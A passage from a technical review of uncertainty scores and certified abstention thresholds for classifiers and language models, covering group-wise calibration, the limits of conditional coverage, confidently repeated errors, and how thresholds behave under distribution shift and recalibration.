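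Salem and colleagues arrange questions in a hierarchy of groups, for example all questions, then subjects, then three levels of difficulty within each subject. They try to certify a separate threshold for each group, dividing δ by the number of groups. The system first checks a new question against the threshold for the most specific group that contains it. If that group has no certified threshold or the score is too high, the system moves to the next broader group, and it abstains if the question fails at every level. The method calibrates each broader group's threshold only on questions left unanswered at the narrower levels, because those are the questions it will be applied to in use.

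The test used 1,172 science questions, half for calibration, in 500 random splits. The target was 10% and δ was 5%.

| Model | Answered, one threshold | Answered, by group | Trials above 10%, one threshold | Trials above 10%, by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold exceeded the target error rate in 9–11% of trials, about twice as often as intended. Salem and colleagues choose the most permissive of 100 thresholds without correcting for the choice, which is a likelier cause than the one they give, that the small calibration set makes the bound loose. An exact binomial bound is valid for any sample size, and a loose one would produce fewer violations. The trials also measure the error rate on a finite test half, which can exceed 10% by chance even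 if the true rate does not. Because the two halves come from one fixed pool, a calibration half with unusually few errors leaves more for the test half.

The paper calls the single-threshold method conformal risk control, but the method uses a binomial bound with a confidence level and is closer to SGR than to the version of conformal risk control that controls average risk.

The science questions had no subject labels, so the only groups were thirds of the questions, ranked by the model's uncertainty score. Certifying each third stops confident answers from offsetting doubtful ones, but it gives no guarantee for groups a user would recognise, such as chemistry questions.

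Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues set a single threshold to answer as many questions as the group method, the two were almost equally safe. In the worst group, the error rate exceeded 10% in 1.0% of trials for both methods with Qwen3-4B, and in 2.0% and 2.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison unfairly favored the single threshold, because they took its answer rate from the group method's results. The group method's practical benefit is therefore that it finds a cautious setting automatically.

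The formal guarantee is also weaker than it appears. The version in the experiments uses the same examples to set thresholds for narrow groups and to calibrate the broader ones, which adds slack to the confidence. The measured slack averaged below 1% but reached 0.34 in the worst case on these questions. A version with separate data for each level removes this slack, but it reduced the share of questions answered by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points. Neither version corrects for the 100 candidate thresholds.

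Small groups limit this approach. With five groups, each test has to pass at the 0.01 level, which takes 44 error-free answers per group. Correcting for 100 thresholds as well would raise this to 88, although testing them in a fixed sequence within each group would keep it at 44. In a hierarchy of 57 subjects with three difficulty levels each, each of the 171 smallest groups would need 81 error-free answers, or nearly 14,000 in total.

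### Can a score bound the error from below?

The tests above concern error rates over many outputs. The lower bound of Choi and colleagues, whose score is u = R × | ‖d‖ − 1 | for a predicted length R and direction d, concerns single predictions. Write R* and d* for the true length and direction, where d* always has length 1. The prediction error is:

error = ‖R d − R* d*‖ ≥ R × ‖d − d*‖ − |R − R*|

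Since d differs from d* by at least the difference between their lengths, R × ‖d − d*‖ is at least u. This gives a slightly simpler form of their bound:

error ≥ u − |R − R*|

The error in length can't be checked for a new input, because R* depends on the true answer, though Choi and colleagues say the error is relatively small in typical trained models. Suppose the true answer is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the network outputs R = 10 and d = (0.3, 0.4). The prediction is exactly (3, 4), but the score is 5. Their claim that high scores certify that an accurate prediction is "mathematically unattainable" therefore needs the condition on R.

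In classification, the correct output has a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, so R* is always 1 and the bound can be computed. But the bound applies to the distance from the correct output, and a prediction can be far from that output and still give the right class. For example, with R = 1 and d = (0.6, 0.1), the score is 0.39 and the distance from (1, 0) is 0.41, but the predicted class is correct.

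Choi and colleagues suggest rejecting a prediction whenever u exceeds the largest error the user can tolerate. This is reasonable if the lengths are accurate, but it guarantees nothing about the remaining predictions, because u is only a lower bound on the error.

Encouraging evidence that the score is useful comes from how well it ranked errors on one private dataset of semiconductor manufacturing measurements. Its correlation with the actual error was 0.84, compared with 0.32 for an ensemble, although the network's predictions were less accurate than the ensemble's (a root mean squared error of 5.40 against 4.68). The plotted errors also lay close to the bound.

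An operator could use labelled examples to replace the assumption about R with a measured limit. With 99 examples, the limit q could be the 95th smallest value of |R − R*|. The error on a new input from the same source would then be at least u − q with 95% probability, on average over calibration sets. That probability applies to all inputs together, and the length errors may well be larger on inputs with high scores, where the bound matters most.

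## What a threshold cannot establish

All the guarantees so far limit a rate over many outputs, but a patient whose scan a system has just accepted wants to know the chance that their own diagnosis is wrong. Without assumptions about the data, no threshold can limit that chance for every patient.

### A rate over many outputs and a verdict on one

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The prediction is a range C(x) that depends on the patient's data x. There are two ways to promise that the range contains the true outcome Y:

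marginal coverage: P( Y in C(X) ) ≥ 1 − α

conditional coverage: P( Y in C(X) | X = x ) ≥ 1 − α, for almost every x

Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average across the whole population. With α = 5%, a doctor's prediction sets could contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can keep the second promise for every possible data distribution. Such a method would have to give ranges of infinite expected length at almost every x, except values that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. For any other x, the calibration set contains no other patient with the same data, and without further assumptions the outcome could change abruptly at that point.

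Accept-or-reject decisions have the same problem. Suppose a classifier is confident but always wrong on a kind of image that makes up 0.1% of inputs. A calibration set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Even if it contains one or two, they hardly affect the overall error rate, so the threshold will probably pass its test. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility proofs for the conditional mean. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, the conditional mean is the chance of error for one input, which is what the patient asked about.

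A natural compromise is to require coverage only for groups that make up at least a share δ of the population. Lowering the overall miss rate to α × δ keeps the miss rate in each of these groups to at most α. For example, a group with a 10% share and a miss rate above 5% would add more than 0.5% to the overall miss rate, so an overall rate of 0.5% rules it out. But ranges with 99.5% coverage are about 43% wider than ranges with 95% coverage if the prediction errors follow a normal distribution. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions. By the same argument, an overall error rate of 1% limits the error rate to 10% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the accepted outputs. Establishing that overall rate for a single threshold at 95% confidence takes 299 error-free examples, compared with 29 for an overall rate of 10%.

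The compromise is so demanding because "every group" includes groups that nobody would think of, such as all the inputs the system gets wrong plus enough others to reach the minimum size. Barber and colleagues therefore also consider a restricted set of groups, such as groups of similar patients, and adapt split conformal prediction to it. The ranges have to get wider as the set of groups becomes more complex. Salem and colleagues' group thresholds are a version of the same remedy, and they help only users whose group the operator thought to include.

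Another remedy is to assume that the chance of error changes gradually between similar inputs, so that calibration examples close to a new input help estimate its chance of error. This is plausible for inputs such as blood pressure and age, but much less so for text, where adding the word "not" can reverse the correct answer. When inputs recur exactly, as at a help desk that receives the same 50 questions word for word, staff can check the answer to each one.

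### The same threshold at two error rates

A rate over many outputs also depends on which outputs they are. Suppose a threshold flags 80% of a system's errors and 10% of its correct outputs. Here is what happens to 10,000 outputs if 2% or 20% of them are wrong:

| | 2% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 160 | 1,600 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 980 | 800 |
| Share of flags that are real errors | 14% | 67% |
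| Errors accepted | 40 | 400 |
| Correct outputs accepted | 8,820 | 7,200 |
| Error rate among accepted outputs | 0.45% | 5.3% |

The threshold works equally well in both columns, in the sense that it divides the odds of an error by 4.5:

odds of error if accepted = odds of error before × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.1)

But the error rate among accepted outputs is almost twelve times higher in the second column. To bring it back to 0.45% while still flagging 10% of correct outputs, the score would have to flag 98.4% of errors.

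The AUROC can be the same in both columns, so a constant AUROC, as on corrupted ImageNet photographs, does not mean that the error rate stays constant.

An operator without new labels might still notice the change, because the share of flagged outputs rises from 11.4% to 24%. If the threshold still flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct outputs, the new error rate follows from the share of flags:

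error rate = (share flagged − 0.1) / 0.7

But the share of outputs flagged would also reach 24% if the error rate stayed at 2% and the threshold started to flag 23% of correct outputs. The operator needs some newly labelled outputs to tell these cases apart.

### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

A low uncertainty score is not evidence that an output is true. A model that always answers "Sydney" to the earlier question about Australia's capital has a semantic entropy of zero.

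Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all have the same meaning. They tested how well several scores separate such errors from correct answers, and did the same for all other errors. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions:

| Score | Other errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
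| Average token log-probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on trivia questions | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from the definition. If every error in the test has zero entropy, a correct answer can only match the errors' entropy or exceed it, so the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5. The other rows are more informative because Tan and colleagues did not use those scores to select the errors. All of those methods did worse on self-consistent errors, including the probe, which uses the model's hidden states.

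How often is a unanimous answer wrong? Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, examined questions for which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Their published figures imply these shares of wrong answers:

| Model | Chinese factual questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23% | 14% |

These shares are also the error rates at the strictest entropy threshold that still accepts anything, and none would meet a 10% target.

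Models make some confident errors even when they know the answer. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model consistently answered correctly and changed the surrounding prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful. The models then got 3–14% of these questions wrong. In a further test with realistic prompts, 9–43% of such errors had high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. Measured by semantic entropy, the share for Mistral 7B was 11% on TriviaQA and 20% on Natural Questions, another set of factual questions. For the instruction-tuned version, it was 23% and 31%. These percentages are shares of errors, so they are not comparable with the shares of unanimous answers in the table above.

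Larger models make fewer errors, but most of the reduction is in inconsistent errors. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen2.5 and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found that the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as model size increased. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, and a score based on agreement will miss a larger share of those models' errors.

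Written reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Qwen3 models can answer with or without it using the same weights, which allowed Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, to isolate the difference. Each model answered every problem eight times. If n of the answers are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, the chance that two wrong answers coincide is:

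C = Σ_a n_a × (n_a − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

If four of five wrong answers are the same, C is 12/20, or 0.6. Reasoning raised the average C for both model sizes on all five benchmarks. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on mathematics problems and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options.

The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, so the remaining errors might come from harder problems. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems with at least two wrong answers in both modes, and the increase persisted in all nine combinations that had enough data. Reasoning also cut the average share of problems with fewer than half the answers correct from 37% to 14%. Reasoning therefore improves accuracy but makes the remaining errors harder to detect by agreement. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a high answer probability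 predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. A threshold set in one mode could therefore reject the better answers in the other.

There is less evidence on commercial models. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. This figure is uncertain because students on a graduate course ran the tests separately and did not record the exact model versions. Some of the agreement also came from a preference for certain option positions.

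The most promising reply is to consult a different model. Only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors led Llama 3.1 70B to consistently make the same errors. Tan and colleagues therefore give the first model's answer to a second model, train a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combine the two probes' scores:

u = (1 − λ) × u_first + λ × u_second

This method takes one pass through the second model and no extra sampling. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, the method raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. But the larger model's probe alone reached 0.874, so most of the gain to 0.879 may come from using a model that can answer more of the questions correctly. An operator who can run the larger model might get better results by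 using it to answer the questions.

Ma and colleagues use a single model and replace the probabilities of the generated tokens with their logits. On questions with unanimous answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.50 to between 0.59 and 0.67, which is useful but far from reliable. They acknowledge that, as with the energy score for classifiers, the training loss does not fix the scale of the logits.

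### Inputs far from the training data

A classifier can also become more confident as its input moves further from anything in the training data. Many networks use the ReLU function, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A network of ReLUs and linear layers computes a function made of linear pieces. If we multiply an input x by a larger and larger number a, it eventually reaches a last piece and stays there. From then on, each logit is a straight line:

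z_k(a × x) = s_k × a + b_k

As a grows, the logit with the largest slope s_k increasingly exceeds the others, so its softmax probability approaches 1. Suppose there are two classes and the first logit exceeds the second by 0.2 × a − 0.5. At a = 1, the second class is slightly more likely, with a probability of 0.57. The first class has a probability of 0.82 at a = 10 and 0.9999 at a = 50. Temperature scaling only delays this increase. With T = 5, the probability reaches 0.9999 at a = 240.

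Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under a mild condition on the weights, a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the origin in almost every direction. The theorem matters less for photographs, because pixel values have a maximum, than for inputs without such a limit, such as a sensor reading in metres that should have been in kilometres. Hein and colleagues also proposed training networks to be unsure about noise images. This can lower confidence closer to the data, but the theorem still applies further out. A feature-density score is less exposed to this problem, unless the network has feature collapse.

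Detecting unfamiliar inputs has a more general limit, because a detector usually trains only on familiar ones. In 2022, Fang and colleagues proved that the task is not learnable in several settings, meaning that no training method is guaranteed to approach the best possible performance whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be, even with unlimited familiar examples.

One obstacle is overlap. Suppose 20% of familiar inputs and 60% of foreign ones look the same to the detector. These are the mistakes among 10,000 inputs if it accepts or rejects all of these lookalikes:

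| Share of foreign inputs | Foreign inputs accepted, if it accepts | Familiar inputs rejected, if it rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 1,980 |
| 90% | 5,400 | 200 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, accepting is better in the first row and rejecting is better in the second. The familiar training examples are the same in both rows, so they cannot show which rule to use.

Learning can fail even without overlap. Two operators might train a detector on the same daytime photographs. For one, night photographs are a normal but rare input that happened to be missing from the sample, while for the other they come from a faulty camera. The detector will treat night scenes the same way for both operators, so it must be wrong for one of them.

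Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable. One case has a finite number of possible inputs, no overlap between familiar and foreign inputs, and a model flexible enough to separate the inputs in any way. Photographs and text are too varied for this result to offer much reassurance. A good result on examples of likely foreign inputs supports a claim only about the sources of those examples. People who choose the inputs, or a training process that rewards low uncertainty, can also lower an uncertainty score without making the output more accurate.

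### Different problems with the same score

A three-class classifier outputs two probabilities that can vary independently, so any continuous formula that reduces them to one score must give some different outputs the same score. Applying a threshold then discards most of the remaining information, because an accept-or-reject decision carries at most one bit, and only 0.47 bits if the system rejects 10% of inputs.

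Suppose two networks classify photographs as cats or dogs. One photograph shows an animal that could be either, one shows a fox, and one is black because something covered the lens. The networks might give these probabilities for "cat":

| Photograph | First network | Second network | 1 − max of mean | Mutual information (bits) | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous animal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Ask a specialist |
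| Fox | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.53 | Add a class or training data |
| Covered lens | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Clean the lens |

The fox, the ambiguous animal and the covered lens all have the same total score. Mutual information distinguishes the fox from the other two, but it cannot distinguish the ambiguous animal from the covered lens, so the operator would need a separate check of image quality.

Text scores have the same weakness. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy does not show whether the model lacks knowledge or has failed in some other way. Experiments by Simhi and colleagues suggest that this difference affects how well steering corrects errors. Steering adds a vector to the model's hidden states that points from the average wrong answer towards the average correct one. It fixed 13–21% of errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, but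 only 5–7% on questions it consistently got wrong. Both groups can include low-certainty and high-certainty errors.

The cause of the uncertainty matters mainly after a rejection, so it makes sense to store the class probabilities, the disagreement between predictions and the results of any input checks along with the final score.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

Even with familiar inputs, a selective classifier usually makes more errors than a perfect ranking would. For a classifier with accuracy a, the ideal accuracy of the accepted answers is 1 up to coverage a and a/c at any higher coverage c. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* defines the gap at each coverage as this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy of the accepted answers, and traces it to five sources:

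| Source | Meaning | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The correct class is uncertain even with perfect knowledge of the data | Cleaner or repeated labels |
| Approximation error | The network does not choose the most likely class | A more capable model |
| Ranking error | The score accepts the wrong inputs | A score that changes the order |
| Sampling error | The test set is finite | More labelled examples |
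| Remaining slack | Training stopped short of the optimum, or the data changed | Better training, adaptation to new data |

Suppose a classifier with 80% accuracy answers half of its inputs. With a perfect ranking, all of those answers would be correct. But even if the score ranked inputs by their true chance of being correct, the accepted half might be only 97% accurate, with two percentage points lost to noise and one to approximation error. If the accepted answers are in fact 92% accurate, ranking error accounts for the other five points of the eight-point gap. Sampling error limits how precisely a test can measure this gap, rather than contributing to it. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of test examples, so halving it takes four times as many examples.

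The paper's theorem bounds the gap by the sum of the terms, but its definition of approximation error seems to be mistaken. For two classes, this error is the difference between the chance that the prediction is correct and the chance that the true class is class 1. The difference is zero whenever the network predicts class 1, however bad that prediction is. Suppose every input has a 10% chance of being in class 1 and the network always predicts class 1. At 10% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 10%, so the gap is 0.9. The noise term is 0.1 and the approximation and ranking terms are zero, so the bound fails.

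The idea works if approximation error is instead defined as the accuracy lost by not choosing the likelier class, which is 0.8 in this example. Measuring both this error and the noise over the inputs that the best possible order would accept then gives a valid bound.

In the experiments, more capable networks came closer to the ideal curve on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap to that curve was larger for images on which human annotators disagreed more. Temperature scaling made the CIFAR-100 probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Deep ensembles reduced it most. The sources of the gap are hard to separate in practice, since a better network often has both better predictions and a better ranking.

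Operators can look for ranking error by training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the original score does on new examples, the score is leaving out usable information. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the score leaves nothing out, because a stronger second model might succeed. Moving the threshold does not correct the ranking, since it changes only how many outputs the system accepts.

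## Thresholds on new data and in working systems

A certified threshold limits the error rate only if new inputs come from the same source as the calibration examples. That condition often fails in use, for example when users ask harder questions, an engineer rewrites the prompt, or a company applies its classifier to a new product. The threshold may then reject too many outputs or accept too many errors.

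### Safe and unsafe failure

Write r(s) for the share of wrong outputs among those with uncertainty score s. The selective risk at threshold t is an average over the accepted outputs:

selective risk = average of r(s) over all outputs with s ≤ t

New data can change the mix of scores, the function r(s), or both. If only the mix changes and r(s) rises with s, the selective risk cannot exceed r(t). In the earlier example of Franc and Prusa's rule, a threshold of 20% gave an average error rate of 10%. If r(s) stays the same, harder inputs could raise that average to 20% at most.

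There is no such limit if r(s) itself changes. When outputs with a given score are correct more often than before, the system rejects outputs it could have accepted, which is wasteful but safe. When they are wrong more often, it accepts too many errors, which is unsafe. Operators need labels to count errors, but not to count rejections.

Salem and colleagues calibrated a threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then applied it to a set in which half were hard. On that set, the error rate among answered questions exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials with Qwen3-4B, 32% with Llama-3.1-8B and 15% with Gemma-3-4B. When the mix of questions was unchanged, the figure for Qwen3-4B was 11%.

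Qwen's average error rate rose only from 7.0% to 9.9%, so many of the breaches must have been small, though the paper calls the result a catastrophic failure. The formula predicts small breaches here because the paper defined difficulty by the uncertainty score itself, which changes the mix of scores but leaves r(s) roughly as it was. When the paper defined difficulty by a different model's score, the breach rates were 31%, 36% and 39%. Separate thresholds for the three levels of difficulty reduced these to 2%, 2% and 7%.

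A more extreme experiment set the threshold on easy questions only and applied it to hard ones. With difficulty again defined by another model, Qwen was wrong on 23% of the questions it answered. When the threshold was set on hard questions and applied to easy ones, with difficulty defined by the model's own score, the system answered nothing, although a threshold set on the easy questions would have let it answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%. Probably no threshold passed the test on hard questions, so the system rejected everything by default. Salem and colleagues instead attribute the result to a threshold that was too strict, but every easy question has a lower score than every hard one by definition, so any threshold that accepts a single hard question also accepts all the easy ones.

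### From one question set to another

The same study applied thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam with ten options per question, to ARC, the four-option science questions. Llama answered 28.8% of ARC questions with the MMLU-Pro threshold and 69.5% with one set on ARC. The MMLU-Pro threshold was already strict, since Llama answered only 9.1% of MMLU-Pro questions with it. The transferred threshold seems to fail safely, because Llama answers fewer questions, but the published results give only the share answered, not the error rate.

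Qwen and Gemma answered no ARC questions with thresholds set on MMLU-Pro, but this is weak evidence about whether thresholds transfer. Both models were wrong on more than 56% of MMLU-Pro questions and could not answer any of them within the 10% target, so there was no usable threshold to apply to ARC. In a second experiment, which moved from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the system also answered nothing. The target itself was probably the obstacle, because the system still answered nothing when Salem and colleagues calibrated it on 500 labelled TriviaQA questions. They conclude instead that the two datasets are incompatible.

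### Changing the prompt

A new prompt can change the error rate even if the questions stay the same. Salem and colleagues set thresholds with a default prompt, again with a target of 10%, and then switched to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning or one in formal academic language.

| Model | New prompt | Old threshold: answered | Old threshold: wrong | Recalibrated: answered | Recalibrated: wrong |
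|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reasoning | 67.4% | 20.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Formal | 90.0% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reasoning | 52.5% | 4.3% | 64.0% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formal | 81.2% | 9.9% | 76.0% | 7.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Reasoning | 35.4% | 4.8% | 46.0% | 7.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Formal | 50.4% | 6.2% | 59.9% | 7.3% |

The reasoning prompt caused an unsafe failure in Qwen and a safe one in the other two models. An operator who watched only the share of answered questions could not have told the two kinds of failure apart, because that share fell by about 20 percentage points for both Qwen and Llama. The error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3% for Qwen but fell from 7.7% to 4.3% for Llama.

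Salem and colleagues attribute Qwen's result to higher uncertainty scores under the reasoning prompt, even on correct answers. That would explain why Qwen answered less often, but not why a larger share of its answers were wrong. For that share to rise, wrong answers must have kept low scores. This would fit Althoubi's finding that reasoning can make a Qwen3 model more confident in its remaining errors.

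Reducing the numerical precision of a model's weights saves memory but also changes its scores. With Gemma, going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights cut the share of answered questions from 29.4% to 5.8%, even though the study recalibrated the threshold at each precision. The study did not test keeping the old threshold after a change in precision, but it recommends against this.

### Thresholds for long texts

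Goren and colleagues report that thresholds transfer better in their system, which makes doubtful claims less specific. For each claim in a calibration set, they find the lowest confidence threshold at which the selected version of the claim is correct. As in split conformal prediction, they then use the 1 − α quantile of these values as the threshold, where α is the target error rate.

Thresholds chosen on LongFact, which has questions from 38 subjects, were applied to FactScore, which asks for biographies. Error rates on the biographies stayed broadly in line with the targets, especially when the targets were low, although the results were worse than on LongFact. The published curve is an average over five models, so it could look accurate even if the threshold was too strict for one model and too lax for another.

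Both question sets ask for encyclopaedic facts, and the same automatic checker compared the claims with Wikipedia. The method also picks a quantile instead of requiring a threshold to pass a test, so it rarely rejects everything. These factors could explain why the result looks so much better than the one for the move from MMLU-Pro to ARC.

The formal guarantee has two limitations. It assumes that claims are interchangeable, but related claims in one biography are often all correct or all wrong, for example if the model has confused two people. A thousand claims from 50 texts therefore provide less evidence than a thousand independent ones. The theorem also appears to measure errors as a share of all the original claims, including deleted ones, so the error rate among the remaining claims could exceed the target, as it can with conformal risk control.

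### One threshold for many tasks

In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), Saeed, Kumar and colleagues tested thresholds on language models that choose from a numbered list of options, as a company might use to route customer messages. They fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks, including classifying news and film reviews. They then tested the models on nine new or altered datasets, including banking requests with 77 possible labels, general-knowledge questions, news with unusual topic frequencies, and familiar tasks with reordered or reworded options. Three training runs per model gave 27 tests.

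Most of the thresholds came from a fixed-sequence *Learn then Test* procedure with 90% confidence. The target error rate was 10%. "Pooled" thresholds used calibration examples from the four training tasks and two others that stood in for unfamiliar data.

| Score and threshold | Answered, 0.6B | Tests above 10%, 0.6B | Answered, 4B | Tests above 10%, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, pooled | 43.4% | 15 of 27 | 55.5% | 5 of 27 |
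| Conformal set with a single option | 53.6% | 14 of 27 | 73.8% | 9 of 27 |
| Learned score, pooled | 37.9% | 5 of 27 | 55.8% | 3 of 27 |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33.3% | 4 of 27 | 60.1% | 6 of 27 |
| Same score, stricter of two thresholds | 32.8% | 3 of 27 | 52.7% | 2 of 27 |

The learned score is a logistic regression that predicts errors from the largest probability, the margin, the entropy and the number of options. On the smaller model it caused a third as many breaches as the largest probability, but it ranked errors within each set hardly any better (average AURC 0.228 against 0.229). Its advantage is that a given value has a more similar meaning across tasks. A largest probability of 0.6 is weak evidence with two options but much stronger evidence with 77. An operator who needs one threshold for several tasks should test how well it transfers, because AUROC and AURC within each task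 do not measure this.

This advantage depended on fine-tuning. With the original 4-billion-parameter model, using the largest probability allowed 52.6% of inputs to be answered with no breaches, while the full system could not certify any threshold at the 10% target.

The breach counts also make rules that abstain a lot look better than they are. In the one training run with detailed results, the pooled learned score produced no answers on the banking or financial-news sets. At a stricter target of 5%, the full system had no breaches, but it answered none of the inputs with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one.

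General-knowledge questions from MMLU caused clear unsafe failures. In streams of these questions, the larger model answered 66.5% with the pooled learned score and was wrong on 16% of them. Another test removed the correct option, so every possible answer was wrong, but the full system still answered about 60% of the time with either model.

### Noticing that the data have changed

Saeed and colleagues also tried to detect changes without labels, so that the system could switch to a stricter threshold. They simulated streams with 200 familiar inputs followed by 200 from a changed source. Detectors based on the distance between new inputs and familiar ones flagged 97–98% of the streams with new subjects, after about 12 inputs. But they flagged at most 1% of the streams in which only the class frequencies had changed.

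A simple count of the model's predicted labels detected the change in 95% of those streams with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. It also gave false alarms on 6% and 10% of unchanged streams, above the intended 5%. The change did little harm in this experiment, since accuracy on the news articles stayed about as high as on the familiar tasks.

The remaining answers can still contain too many errors after a change is detected and the threshold is tightened. After an alarm on the general-knowledge questions, the stricter threshold lowered the share of streams above 10% error from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On customer requests that might match none of the options, that share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model. The stricter threshold also cut the share of requests answered from 14% to 5%, and the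 average error rate among answered requests rose slightly.

### Recalibration and its price

The most direct remedy is to label some of the new data and set the threshold again. Salem and colleagues measured how many labels Llama needed on ARC:

| Labelled ARC questions | Answered, ARC labels only | Answered, pooled with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
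| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With 25 labels, the system cannot answer anything, because a 10% target requires at least 29 error-free answers. With 100 or more, it answers far more questions without the old data. Pooling keeps many harder MMLU-Pro questions in the calibration set, and errors on them lower the threshold. Old labels are useful mainly when new ones are very scarce, and a threshold set on such a mixture has no guarantee for ARC alone.

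Saeed and colleagues recertified thresholds with 160 labels per task after further training. With the threshold from the original tasks, the system had answered none of the customer requests. With the new threshold, the smaller model answered 44.5% of them with an error rate of 4.5%, and the larger one answered 67.0% with an error rate of 3.5%. The smaller model's error rate was higher on other tasks, at 11.6% on the original tasks and 40% on financial news. The 40% comes from only about five answers, two of them wrong.

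Wrong labels can undo the benefit. If a share η of calibration labels is flipped at random and the true error rate is e, the measured error rate is:

measured error = η + e × (1 − 2η)

With η = 5%, the true error rate has to be below 5.6% for the measured one to stay under 10%. With η = 10%, the measured error rate is 10% even if every answer is correct. In the experiment by Salem and colleagues, flipping 5% of the labels cut the share of questions that Qwen answered from 84.9% to 56.6%, and flipping 10% cut it to 8.5%. They consider this failure desirable because it is safe. That holds for random flips, but a lenient grader makes the measured error rate too low. If the grader marks half of the wrong answers as correct, a true error rate of 20% is measured as 10%.

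Weighted conformal methods try to avoid new labels. They give each old calibration example a weight equal to how much more common such inputs are in the new data:

w(x) = (frequency of x in the new data) / (frequency of x in the old data)

In the earlier mix, 80% of the questions were easy (5% wrong) and 20% were hard (30% wrong), so the overall error rate was 10%. If half of the accepted questions in the new data are hard, each easy example gets a weight of 0.625 and each hard one 2.5, and the weighted error rate is 17.5%. The operator can then choose a stricter threshold.

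This correction makes the estimate noisier, because a few heavily weighted examples determine much of the result. One hundred examples with these weights give about as much precision as 64 equally weighted ones. Weighting also assumes that the chance of error for a given input has not changed, so it can't correct for a new prompt. It also requires old examples that resemble the new inputs and a good estimate of w(x). For Llama, weighting MMLU-Pro questions to resemble ARC raised the share answered from 28.8% to 37.8%, little more than half of the result with 500 new labels.

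Online adjustment instead changes the threshold as feedback arrives. After each answered input, the operator sets:

new t = t − η × (e − α)

where e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, and η is now a step size. With α = 10% and η = 0.01, each error lowers the threshold by 0.009 and each correct answer raises it by 0.001. Adding up the changes over T answers gives:

average error rate = α + (first t − last t) / (η × T)

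As long as t stays between 0 and 1, the average error rate is within 1/(η × T) of the target, however the data change. With η = 0.01, that is one percentage point after 10,000 answers. Saeed and colleagues mention adaptive conformal methods, which apply a similar idea to prediction sets. Someone has to check the answers promptly, and the system detects a change only through its errors. If the threshold falls so low that the system answers nothing, the feedback stops, so the operator has to keep checking some rejected outputs.

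### Tuning quantum dots

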